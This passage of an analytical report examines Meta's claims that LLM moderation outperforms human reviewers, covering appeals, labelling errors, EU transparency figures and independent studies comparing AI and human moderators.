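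Instagram also has few penalties between a warning and a ban. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, and only stops them from broadcasting live. Meta had restricted the account in this case that way ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but this wouldn't have hindered someone who was posting threats as pictures. A temporary suspension would also be safer when Meta isn't sure, since Meta could reverse a mistake before the user lost much.

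The Board made no formal recommendations, because the case was a pilot, but it set out principles for all platforms, including that they report how many accounts they disable and under which rules. Those totals would help, but outsiders would still need a precision figure for accounts to know how many bans were wrong.

The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced the next account case on 2 December. A human reviewer made the decision in this case. The account had posted nothing except a profile picture showing leaders of a Romanian fascist movement, and its name contained a racial slur. Meta asked for guidance on when a profile alone justifies a ban. Replacing the reviewer with an AI wouldn't resolve this, because the difficulty is deciding what the rule should be.

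### Why successful appeals undercount mistakes

The number of successful appeals can't substitute for a precision figure, because it includes a mistake only if the user appeals and the appeal succeeds. Suppose Meta wrongly bans 1,000 people. If 600 appeal and Meta restores 200 of their accounts, the count includes only 200 of the 1,000 mistakes.

Some people don't appeal because they don't understand what they did wrong. Others give up or open a new account, and some commenters told the Board that they couldn't find a way to appeal. Meta could reduce the number of successful appeals by making it harder to appeal, without making fewer mistakes.

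Appeals can also repeat the original error. Commenters told the Oversight Board that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board warned that an appeal is ineffective if a company runs the same decision through the same automated process. Constantin describes a couple in Portugal whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged its accounts for deletion in March 2026. A week later, Meta rejected their appeal, in what Constantin calls an automated decision, and told them they couldn't request another review. Constantin also reports that Meta said in March it would give AI more power to handle appeals. Meta announced that month that people would still play "a key role" in appeals of disabled accounts, but this doesn't guarantee that a person decides each one.

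Human review doesn't guarantee a correct result either. A former teacher in London lost his Instagram account in May 2025 over alleged child sexual exploitation and spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the violation. Meta restored the account at the end of July and apologised, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about the case. If Meta had counted mistakes in June, it would have recorded this ban as correct.

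Meta's precision estimate avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on complaints. A random sample can include a wrongly removed post whose owner never noticed. Meta could sample disabled accounts in the same way, with labellers who can see the whole account and don't know the earlier decision.

### Reports to the police

Several users told the BBC that being falsely accused of child abuse also made them worry that the police might come. US law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to investigators. Meta sent over 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025, up from just over 2 million in the previous quarter. It presents the totals as transparency about its efforts to find and report exploitation.

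Members of a US task force on internet crimes against children said Meta's automated tools were flooding them with "junk" reports, according to Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* (2026). An agent testified in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta that his department had received twice as many tips from the company in 2025 as in 2024, and that many lacked essential images, videos or text.

The testimony supports the complaint about report quality, but it doesn't establish how many reports were bad nationwide or whether LLMs produced them. Most of that period came before Meta deployed the new systems. A wider legal duty to report may explain part of the increase, since a company that risks penalties for not reporting has good reason to report doubtful cases. A report can also be useless to the police even when Meta was right to remove the content, for example if it leaves out the message that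 shows who sent a picture, and the removal would still count as correct when calculating precision.

Human review has a legal advantage apart from accuracy. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*, US police need a warrant to open a report if nobody at the company has looked at the material, and getting one can take days or weeks. If Meta replaces reviewers with a more accurate AI, investigators could receive better reports but have to wait longer to open them.

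## Who decides which decisions were right, and can outsiders check?

Scoring an AI moderator requires someone to decide what the right answers were. Meta gives that role to its "most experienced reviewers" in the tests an AI system must pass before deployment. Their judgements serve as reference labels, the answers Meta treats as correct. To pass, the system must consistently beat current methods.

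An AI can outscore human reviewers on a test that uses other people's decisions as the correct answers. Suppose an experienced reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 100 posts, and those decisions count as correct. An ordinary reviewer, with thirty seconds per post, makes the same decision on 88 of them and the AI does so on 94, so the AI beats the ordinary reviewer. But no AI can beat the experienced reviewer, because every disagreement between them counts as the AI's mistake. If Meta scored its March tests this way, "better than people" can only mean better than the ordinary reviewers it tested.

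### When the answer key is wrong

Meta admits that the experienced reviewers who label its samples sometimes mistake a violation for a harmless post, or the reverse. Such errors can make an AI look worse or better than it is.

In this invented example, the experts' reference labels are wrong for 100 of 2,000 posts. One AI makes mistakes unrelated to the experts' mistakes, while the other has learned to repeat all 100 of them.

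| Invented figures for 2,000 posts | Reviewers | AI with unrelated mistakes | AI that copies the experts' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Real mistakes the test misses, because the label is wrong too | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Correct decisions the test counts as mistakes | 90 | 95 | 0 |
| Mistakes according to the test | 280 | 190 | 100 |
| Apparent reduction compared with reviewers | – | 32% | 64% |

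The AI with unrelated mistakes makes half as many mistakes as the reviewers, but the test shows a reduction of only 32%. The AI that copies the experts is no better than the reviewers, yet it appears to make 64% fewer mistakes. Errors in the labels alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one Meta reported, though this doesn't show that anything similar happened in Meta's solicitation test.

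Reviewers may also share the experts' mistakes, since they work from the same internal guidance. If the reviewers in the example repeated all 100 mistakes, they would get the same score as the copying AI. In the Oversight Board's case about the couple raising money for surgery, the guidance probably caused the mistake. If an expert and an AI had both followed it literally, both would have been wrong, but their agreement would have counted as a success in the test.

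When Meta estimates precision, it sometimes asks up to three people to review the same post, which reduces random errors. If each person misjudges 5% of posts at random, going with the majority lowers the error rate to about 0.7%. A majority vote doesn't help when all three have learned the same misreading of a rule.

### A labelling change on Instagram

In late 2025, Meta's measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta wrote that prevalence "appeared to increase" because it had improved reviewer training and the review process, which affected how people labelled the samples. If that fully explains the rise, the change in labelling raised the published figure by about half while users saw no more nudity than before.

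In its report for the previous quarter, which The Post Millennial quoted in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Meta had given largely the same explanation for a change in prevalence.

At the midpoint of each range, about 65 views counted as violating under the old labels for every 100 under the new ones. An AI that flagged exactly those 100 would have 100% precision against the new labels and 65% against the old ones, although its decisions would be the same. Meta could show how much the retraining mattered by having its retrained reviewers relabel an old sample. It hasn't said whether the retraining also affected labels for solicitation, or whether the March tests used labels from before or after the retraining.

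### Learning from the people it replaces

Meta trains its AI on reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. An AI that learns from reviewers can still outperform them. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove one in ten photos in which a model tags her photographer. An AI that learns what reviewers usually do will leave all these photos up, and so make fewer mistakes than they do. But if reviewers wrongly remove nine in ten, the AI will remove them all.

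This kind of training can therefore correct reviewers' occasional slips but make the AI repeat their common mistakes every time. Experienced reviewers would notice those repeated mistakes if they understood the rule better than their colleagues did. If they made the same mistakes themselves, the AI would appear to make no errors.

### When AI does the measuring too

In March 2026 Meta said it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. AI could help because violations make up so few views that a precise estimate requires many labels. To estimate prevalence as narrowly as 0.10–0.11% with 95% confidence, Meta would need people to label about 1.6 million views in a simple random sample. Meta can reduce that number by sampling suspicious posts more heavily, but AI could still label far more than people could.

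The AI used for measurement may miss the same kinds of content as the AI used for enforcement. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 views are of nudity, and 30 of those are of a kind that Meta's enforcement AI doesn't recognise. People labelling a sample would recognise all of it and put prevalence at 0.10%. A measurement AI that missed the same kind would put it at 0.07%. Switching from people to the AI would make prevalence appear to fall by 30%, with no change in what users saw.

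In its next report, Meta credited LLMs with a drop of about that size in nudity on Facebook. The report's key takeaways didn't mention whether AI had also helped to label the samples. The drop may be entirely real, and better labelling can also raise a figure, as it did on Instagram. But the change Meta attributed to labelling on Instagram was at least as large as the drop it credited to LLMs on Facebook.

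Expert audits can expose these shared errors if the experts label random samples without knowing the AI's answer. The samples need to include posts the AI left up, since an audit of removals alone can't find missed violations. Checking only the posts where two AI systems disagree would overlook any errors they share. Even a well-designed audit needs a large sample to find many missed violations. If 30 in every 100,000 views are of violations the AI missed, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain about three.

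Meta says in its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) that it regularly audits random samples of decisions by both software and reviewers. It also tracks how many posts each tool acts on and how often users successfully appeal, and its engineers may investigate if those numbers look abnormal. This tracking should help them notice a sudden fault, but it is less likely to reveal a mistake that was there from the start, because the numbers would look normal.

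These safeguards depend on enough skilled people to run them. Meta says it plans to strengthen its in-house team of specialists while relying less on contractors. But an insider cited by The Decoder said there wasn't enough oversight for such a rapid rollout.

### What Meta left out of its March results

Meta didn't publish any of the following details for the tests it announced in March.

| Missing detail | Why it matters |
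|---|---|
| Sample size and confidence ranges | If reviewers made 10 mistakes in 100 removals and the AI made 4, the rate fell by 60%. With samples that small, two equally good moderators would differ by that much about one time in ten. |
| Dates | Reviewer training, the rules and scammers' tactics all change over time. |
| Languages | A good result in English may not hold in Estonian. |
| Baseline error rates | A 60% reduction takes an error rate of 10% down to 4%, but one of 50% only down to 20%. |
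| The people compared | New contractors under time pressure are easier to beat than experienced specialists. |
| Model version | Meta has reportedly told staff to switch to a different model since, so the results may not apply to the one it uses now. |

Meta could publish all of this without revealing any user's posts. Sample sizes and dates wouldn't help scammers, though other details might, such as the exact signals a model uses.

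### What EU law makes Meta disclose

The Digital Services Act requires Meta to reveal more than it does voluntarily. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish a report every six months on the accuracy of their automated moderation, with separate figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages. They must also report how many reviewers they have for each language, undergo an independent audit every year, and send a record of each moderation decision to a public database.

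For the first half of 2025, Meta measured accuracy by the share of automated actions it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary, unpaid content on Facebook, the share ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. These rates are all above the overall rate, presumably because the overall rate also covers huge numbers of fake accounts that Meta seldom restores.

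These rates are a poor guide to how well the software understands a language. The rate was 20.6% in Spanish, for which Meta had 3,045 reviewers, and 6.4% in Estonian, for which it had three. The software may be better at Estonian, but Spanish speakers may also appeal more often, or their appeals may be more likely to reach someone who understands the post. Meta calls the measure "directionally approximate".

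According to the same report, Meta terminated about 108.7 million Facebook accounts in the EU over those six months, 97% of them automatically, and restored about 862,000 accounts after appeals. Some of the restored accounts may have been banned before that period, and not every restoration means the ban was a mistake.

### Meta's figures for recall

Since July 2025, platforms have had to follow a standard template for these reports, which asks for precision and recall. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first reports to use it, covering the second half of 2025. Meta gave these figures for its automated moderation:

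| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |

By Meta's own figures, its automated systems missed almost half of violations on Facebook and about a quarter on Instagram. Nothing in Meta's regular enforcement report indicates this.

Facebook's accuracy can round to 100% even though its system misses many violations, because most posts are harmless. Suppose a million posts include 1,000 violations. A system with Facebook's precision and recall would miss 480 of them and wrongly remove about 22 harmless posts, but it would still classify about 99.95% of the posts correctly.

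The figures don't allow a fair comparison with other platforms. X reported a recall of almost 99%, while YouTube reported 0.15% for content from users and more than 99.9% for ads. Differences this large suggest the companies calculated recall differently.

Facebook's 96% precision is also well above the roughly 90% that Meta reported worldwide for part of the same period. The worldwide figure includes decisions by human reviewers, but the gap doesn't establish that they were less precise than software, because the two figures cover different countries and may cover different kinds of content. If reviewers did account for the whole gap, and software made four in five removals, as it did for ordinary Facebook content in the EU in early 2025, the reviewers' precision would be about 66%. A figure that low would strongly support Meta's case, which is a reason to ask Meta for the reviewers' actual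 precision.

### Reviewers and decisions

*Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, a research centre in the Danish government, looked at the same set of reports. It counted 2,961 Spanish-speaking and 1,923 Portuguese-speaking reviewers at Meta, but still only a handful for Estonian, Latvian and Maltese. Six months earlier, Meta had reported 3,045 for Spanish and 2,154 for Portuguese. The drop might be an early sign of the shift away from contractors or a result of the new reporting rules. Many of these reviewers also handle posts from outside the EU, and the counts don't show how many hours they work.

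To test Meta's claims, outsiders would need to separate decisions by software from decisions by people. The EU's public database should make this possible, but Trujillo and colleagues found that Meta had labelled none of its decisions there as fully automated, even though its own reports describe extensive automation. The database also leaves out the posts, so nobody can use it to check whether Meta was right to remove one.

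Meta's categories also make it hard to follow a particular kind of violation from one report to the next. The Danish centre found that Meta had filed 70% of its decisions on Facebook, and 49% on Instagram, under "other".

Even so, when Trujillo and colleagues scored eight social media platforms on the quality of their reporting, Facebook and Instagram had the joint highest scores for both their reports and their database records. But even full compliance with the reporting rules wouldn't let outsiders compare Meta's AI with its human reviewers.

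EU users can also take disputes to certified bodies outside Meta, which decide whether Meta was right. In the first half of 2025, Meta received 491 decisions from these bodies about Facebook, and 295 of them (60%) went against it. Meta reported implementing the decisions in 32% of disputes. The results show that independent reviewers often disagree with Meta about which decisions were right in contested cases. They don't show how often Meta is wrong overall, because people go to these bodies when they think Meta has made a mistake.

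### What the audits cover

The yearly audits check whether a platform fulfils its duties under the Digital Services Act, but they don't compare AI with human reviewers. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out that neither the audits nor the platforms' own risk assessments address whether companies are keeping users safe.

Meta's first audit, in 2024, found full compliance with over 90% of the 54 provisions it examined, according to MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles*. Five areas needed adjustments.

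Facebook and Instagram neither passed nor failed the next audit. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the auditors had given no overall opinion on either platform because so many European Commission investigations were still open. KPMG also reported that auditors had criticised some platforms for not publishing accuracy figures by language, but Meta had published figures for all 24 languages. On 1 December 2026, Scott and Jahangir wrote that platforms had yet to publish some of that year's documents.

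The European Commission can investigate more than an auditor who checks Meta's paperwork. Its preliminary finding on scam ads came from its own investigation and didn't depend on Meta's choice of statistics. The Commission noted that the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta kept identifying the problem in its reports but, in the Commission's view, didn't do enough about it.

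The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, such as the number of comments on a post, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Better access would help researchers find scams that Meta missed, but it wouldn't reveal much about wrongful removals, since a removed post is no longer public.

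Meta has separately promised to improve its systems for reporting illegal content and appealing decisions. The European Commission made those promises legally binding on 30 November 2026, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, and Meta has four months to carry them out. If reporting becomes easier, the number of user reports in the EU could rise even if moderation improves.

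### Could the EU figures confirm or refute the March claims?

Outsiders can't use the EU figures to determine whether Meta's March results were correct. The figures combine results from LLMs and older software, and they don't list phishing or celebrity impersonation separately. Most importantly, the law requires accuracy figures only for automated moderation, so Meta doesn't have to publish its human reviewers' error rate, which outsiders would need to compare them with the AI.

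Meta's claims would be exaggerated if they were taken to mean that a new system catches twice as many violations across the board. If Meta's automation already caught 52% of violations on Facebook, doubling that would mean catching 104% of them. On Instagram, where recall was 73%, a new system could catch at most about 37% more. A doubling is possible only where existing methods miss at least half of violations, or in comparison with reviewers who see only part of the content.

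Later reports could also provide evidence against a broad claim of improvement. If LLMs find many violations that the older software missed, Facebook's recall should rise well above 52% as they replace that software, without a drop in precision. If recall stays near 52%, either the gains are limited to a few kinds of violation or the early tests overstated how well the new systems work.

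## What do independent tests of AI against human moderators find?

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has published the tests closest to the one Meta described. It scored people and LLMs on the same material and reported both precision and recall. Pinterest isn't neutral, though, because it also uses LLMs to label content.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine et al., 2026) scored LLMs and ordinary reviewers on adult content, the nearest category to sexual solicitation, against specialists' decisions on which items broke the rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) tested newer models in two policy areas, called A and B. The human baseline was one trained, non-expert reviewer from an outsourcing firm, much like the contractors who do most of Meta's reviewing.

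The table gives differences from a single reviewer, in percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and the other models from early 2026.

| Who judged | Recall | Precision | Share of harmless items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult content** | | | |
| Majority of three people | +4.0 | +2.5 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +13.5 | −8.2 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5, cautious prompt | −10.3 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
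| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | +22.5 | −19.8 | +47.7 |
| **Policy area A** | | | |
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | +3.4 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | +1.7 | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | −4.3 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | +1.7 | −2.7 |
| Majority of three LLM answers | −5.0 | +3.7 | −2.7 |

No model in either study beat a single human reviewer on both recall and precision. With one prompt, GPT-5 caught far more adult content than the reviewer but flagged many more harmless items. With a cautious prompt, it flagged about as many harmless items as the reviewer but caught less adult content.

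Pinterest published only the differences between the AI and the single reviewer, but those for adult content imply that the reviewer had a precision of about 90% and a recall of about 75%. Even a perfect AI could therefore have caught only a third more than the reviewer did. GPT-5 with the balanced prompt caught nearly a fifth more, but about 18% of its flags were wrong, compared with about 10% of the reviewer's.

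By early 2026, LLMs performed about as well as one contract reviewer. In policy area B, a majority vote of three LLM answers came within a percentage point of the reviewer on both measures. The case for using LLMs rests mainly on cost and volume. Dobi and colleagues report that LLM labels cost about 95% less and that their system labels over a million items a day. Pinterest uses these labels to measure prevalence, not to decide what to remove.

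### Professional reviewers and video

People did much better in a test by Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. For *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), Levi, Levi and colleagues collected 1,500 videos in a dozen languages from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Professional reviewers and six AI models judged whether the first minute of each video featured drugs, alcohol or tobacco; death, injury or military conflict; or content for children.

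| | Precision | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 98% | 97% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | $56 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | $419 |

The reference labels favoured the human reviewers this time, because they came from the reviewers' own decisions. A senior colleague checked a sample of those decisions, so the reviewers' 98% score mostly measures how often that colleague agreed with them.

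All six models misclassified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Two made the same mistake with a video called "grass dealer", which was about a lawn-care company. The models generally did worse on videos that weren't in English. They correctly classified one video that the human reviewer got wrong, because they recognised a fictional serial killer.

These models are now about two years old or more. A model from late 2026 may well recognize a lawn-care company, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how current systems perform.

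### Comparing AI with a live moderation system

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models against a different baseline. The researchers gave the models the written rules of Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions, and compared the results with Bluesky's own decisions. Bluesky uses software to find sexual and graphic content, while its human moderators label threats, intolerance and rudeness. Three of the researchers, none of them a professional moderator, decided the correct answers.

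On 1,000 posts chosen at random, the results were as follows.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Gemma 4, which anyone can download | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |

Gemini 3.5 caught more than five times as many violations as Bluesky did, but almost half of the posts it flagged were harmless. The exact ratio is uncertain because the sample contained only about 27 violations, and Bluesky had caught about three of them.

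Bluesky's low recall doesn't mean its moderators are bad at judging posts, since they may never have seen most of the violations.

The study also tested how well models handle long rules. Bluesky's rules are about 3,000 words long and Meta's are about 26,000. Giving the models detailed rules instead of only short definitions roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and made their decisions more accurate. But when the researchers asked Gemma 4 for the reasons behind its decisions, it never cited half of Bluesky's 177 rules, so a model may not use every rule in its prompt.

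Gemini 3.5 cost about a cent per post. With detailed rules, its decisions and those of the other models were quite stable, but two models often applied the same rule differently, with one labeling a post rude and the other labeling it safe. When two of the researchers judged these disagreements, they often couldn't agree on which model was right.

### Scams, phishing and fake accounts

Studies of scam detection rarely include human reviewers, but they do test whether LLMs detect scams as well as Meta's announcement might suggest. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) asked nine LLMs to sort 2,742 messages and posts into "scam", "clean" and "uncertain". The best, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, got 65% right, compared with the 47% it would have scored by answering "scam" every time.

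Part of the difficulty was missing information. The researchers labelled 802 of the samples "uncertain" because even an expert would have needed more details, such as the sender's address. Meta can give its own systems much of this information, so they should do better than a model that sees only a screenshot.

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu, Butler and colleagues, 2026) draws on 175,430 English-language scam conversations that Reddit users reported between 2020 and 2025. In its tests, LLMs had false alarm rates of up to 60.2% and missed up to 18.8% of scams.

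The LLMs and other tools did worst on scams that begin with a conversation, such as a fake romance or a text sent to a "wrong number". Reports of these grew by almost 100% a year, compared with 57% for scams that rely on a link. Meta's figure of 5,000 attempts a day measures success against phishing, so it is weak evidence of how well AI catches the fastest-growing scams.

Phishing tests can also make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. In *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026), four AI systems caught 92% to 98% of phishing emails, but only 65% to 71% of the emails they flagged were phishing. The scores of the best system, Jev, imply that about half the test emails were phishing and that Jev flagged about 38% of the legitimate ones. If only one email in 100 were phishing, Jev would flag nearly 40 legitimate emails for every phishing email it caught.

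Published scores for detecting fake accounts are often too high for another reason. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) explains that many tests compare bots with randomly chosen users, who are easy to distinguish from bots. A fairer test would use real people who post as often as bots do. The paper also warns that LLMs analyse text well but often miss behavioural signs, such as many accounts posting at the same moment.

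People may still improve bot detection. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026) cites work by La Gatta and colleagues in which people and AI together detected bots better than either did alone.

### Uneven errors between languages and groups

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, avoided an artificial mixture by sampling 540,000 tweets in eight languages from a single day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers judged each tweet. Only 0.29% were hateful.

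None of the tested AI systems combined high precision with high recall. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, caught most of the hate speech but also flagged a great many harmless tweets. The systems mainly confused hate speech with swearing and insults that targeted no protected group, and they sometimes flagged people who were only quoting hate. They performed particularly poorly in non-European languages.

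Wide language coverage doesn't solve this. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), some moderation models now cover as many as 119 languages, but much of the data behind such models was translated from English by software. Text translated from English is unlikely to contain the local slang people use to insult someone or to offer sex.

Errors can also differ between groups within one language. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested models on 421 sentence templates, filling each with seven groups in turn. Two models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

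Slurs that a group has reclaimed are harder still, because the same word can be an insult or a sign of friendship. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The systems' agreement with those judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, nearly all the systems scored below zero.

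Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some systems and made others worse. One improved mainly because it became less likely to flag anything, including real insults.

This is good evidence that community members understand these posts better than the AI did, but it doesn't show that contractors would. The community members were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a contractor reading one post often can't know. The AI systems were also old, and included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 from 2024.

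### When offenders adapt

All these tests used posts that people wrote without knowing which model would judge them. But scammers on Meta's apps can see which of their posts are removed and change them. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) reports that fixed tests greatly understate how often AI moderation fails when offenders keep adapting.

LLMs seem to handle new tactics better than older classifiers. Topcuoglu and colleagues found that a classifier trained on known scams struggled with unfamiliar ones, while LLMs, which draw on much broader knowledge, did better. This supports Meta's decision to use LLMs against scams, but it doesn't show how they compare with an experienced reviewer.

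None of these studies tested human reviewers against the same adapting offenders. People can be fooled too, and someone has to notice when tactics change, whether humans or AI do the reviewing. Pinterest does this by having specialists regularly label new content and checking whether the LLM's accuracy on it has dropped.

### From a fixed sample to live enforcement

In the Bluesky study, Gemini 3.5's precision depended heavily on the sample. With the same rules, it was 88% on posts that Bluesky had already labelled and 55% on random posts. About 84% of the labelled posts were violations, compared with 2.7% of the random ones, so a much larger share of the random posts were harmless and could be wrongly flagged.

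A live system can reduce this problem by using AI to choose posts for people to judge. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that older AI models rated most suspicious. Out of a million tweets, reviewers could read the top 32,000 and find about 1,450 hateful ones, or one in 22, compared with one in 345 if they read tweets at random. The researchers recommend this approach and argue against moderation without human review, which is close to the opposite of Meta's plan.

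Sending only doubtful cases to human reviewers works less well if the AI is confident when it is wrong. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares classifiers for TikTok hate speech trained on human labels with ones trained on LLM labels. The classifiers trained on LLM labels caught more hate speech, but they were over 90% confident in 11% to 39% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels.

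Live reviewers can also look things up. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) describes an AI system that an online marketplace has used since January 2026 on appeals from blocked sellers. Its decisions matched those of human checkers in 132 of its first 136 cases. In the other four, the checkers had used tools that the AI lacked, such as warehouse stock inspections. The system could ask for more information instead of guessing.

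### Are gains as large as Meta's plausible?

Bluesky's results suggest that an AI can catch far more than twice as many violations as reviewers do when it searches content they may never have seen, so Meta's claim about sexual solicitation is plausible for that kind of comparison. It is much harder to believe that an AI would catch twice as many on the same posts, because reviewers would have to miss at least half of the violations. Pinterest's reviewer missed about a quarter of adult content, and Zefr's professionals missed about 3% of what they were looking for.

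The 60% lower mistake rate is the more surprising half of Meta's claim. At both Pinterest and Bluesky, the models that caught much more than the existing reviewers or system also had lower precision. Meta has advantages that most of these researchers lacked, such as years of its own moderation decisions to train on and access to an account's history. Its result could be real, but none of these studies found an AI that caught twice as much as trained reviewers while making a smaller share of mistakes on the same posts.

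## Did the advantage hold as AI took over more of the reviewing?

On 25 June 2026, three months after the March announcement, the Financial Times reported that LLMs had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests that year. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, attributes this to four people familiar with the plans, which cover ads as well as posts. Meta wanted to reduce human review further by the end of the year, by more than 90% for some types of content. The Decoder dates the switch to 2025, apparently by mistake.

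A review request is an item that would otherwise have gone to a person, so "half" is a share of decisions, not of staff. If half of 1,000 requests take ten seconds each and the rest take a minute, LLMs that handle the 500 quick ones replace only a seventh of the reviewers' working time. Half of review requests also isn't half of all moderation, because Meta's software already made most removals without a reviewer.

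Several outlets got this wrong. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* describes Meta replacing more than 90% of its content review "employees" for certain types of content. Social Media Today (2026) wrote that Meta was replacing "staff" and concluded that AI would soon make virtually all decisions about posts and ads. The OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, leaves out the limit to certain types of content. That limit makes a big difference to the overall share. If those types account for 30% of requests, and LLMs handle 90% of them and half of the rest, LLMs handle 62% of all requests.

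The half probably also includes posts that LLMs cleared as harmless, a job Meta had given them in 2025. Wrongly clearing a post leaves a violation online, while wrongly removing one takes down someone's legitimate post. Meta hasn't published how many of the replaced requests ended in a removal.

### Smaller gains on average

Meta defended the change with new figures from internal tests. According to heise online, LLMs made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations. The Decoder dates these tests to the period since March. Meta gave the same two numbers in the November statement that Harrison Dupré quoted, so either the results had not changed in five months or Meta was repeating old ones.

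The table applies both sets of claims to the reviewers in the earlier invented example, who get 100 of their 1,000 removals wrong.

| Invented figures | Reviewers | AI, March solicitation claim | AI, later average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations correctly removed | 900 | 1,800 | 990 |
| Harmless posts wrongly removed | 100 | 75 | 94 |
| All removals | 1,000 | 1,875 | 1,084 |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 10% | 4% | 8.7% |

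On the later figures, the AI still does better than the reviewers, but only slightly. It finds 90 more violations than they do instead of 900 more, and wrongful removals fall by 6% instead of 25%.

The last column assumes that an "error" is a wrongful removal. If Meta also counted violations that were left up, wrongful removals could have risen even as total errors fell. Suppose the reviewers' queue contains 1,200 violations. They catch 900, miss 300 and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts, which makes 400 errors. An AI with 13% fewer errors makes 348. If it also catches 10% more violations, or 990, it misses 210. The other 138 errors are wrongful removals, 38% more than the reviewers made, even though both of Meta's percentages are true.

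The advantage could drop from "two times more" to 10% without the AI getting worse, because one favourable result can be far above the average over many rules. If ten rules count equally, and LLMs catch twice as many violations as people do on the solicitation rule but the same number on each of the other nine, their average gain is 10%. LLMs also have less room to improve on rules that reviewers already enforce well. And companies tend to announce their best early results, some of which were partly luck.

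The two figures may also come from different kinds of test. An LLM that takes over a review request gets a post that would have gone to a person anyway, so it lacks the advantage an AI gets from searching the whole site. If Meta based its later average on requests like these, that average is a better measure than the solicitation figure of whether AI or human reviewers judge posts better.

The later figures are also easier to reconcile with outside research. If an AI improved on Pinterest's contract reviewer by Meta's averages, its recall on adult content would be about 82% instead of 75%, and its precision about 91% instead of 90%. None of Pinterest's models reached both levels, but the gap is small enough that training on Meta's own decisions could plausibly explain it.

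The AI could do worse than people on some rules and still do better on average. Gains of 40% on half of the rules and losses of 20% on the other half would also average 10%. So an average can't show whether Meta kept its promise to wait until the AI had beaten reviewers in all of its tests. The company has published no later results comparing the AI with reviewers on solicitation, phishing or celebrity impersonation.

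### From Gemini to Muse Spark

Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, according to the Financial Times, but by June it had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Heise online describes Muse Spark as the first of a series from Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

Meta didn't name the model behind its March results. If it was Gemini, the best-known figures come from a model Meta has since decided to replace. The later averages could come from Gemini, its replacement, or both.

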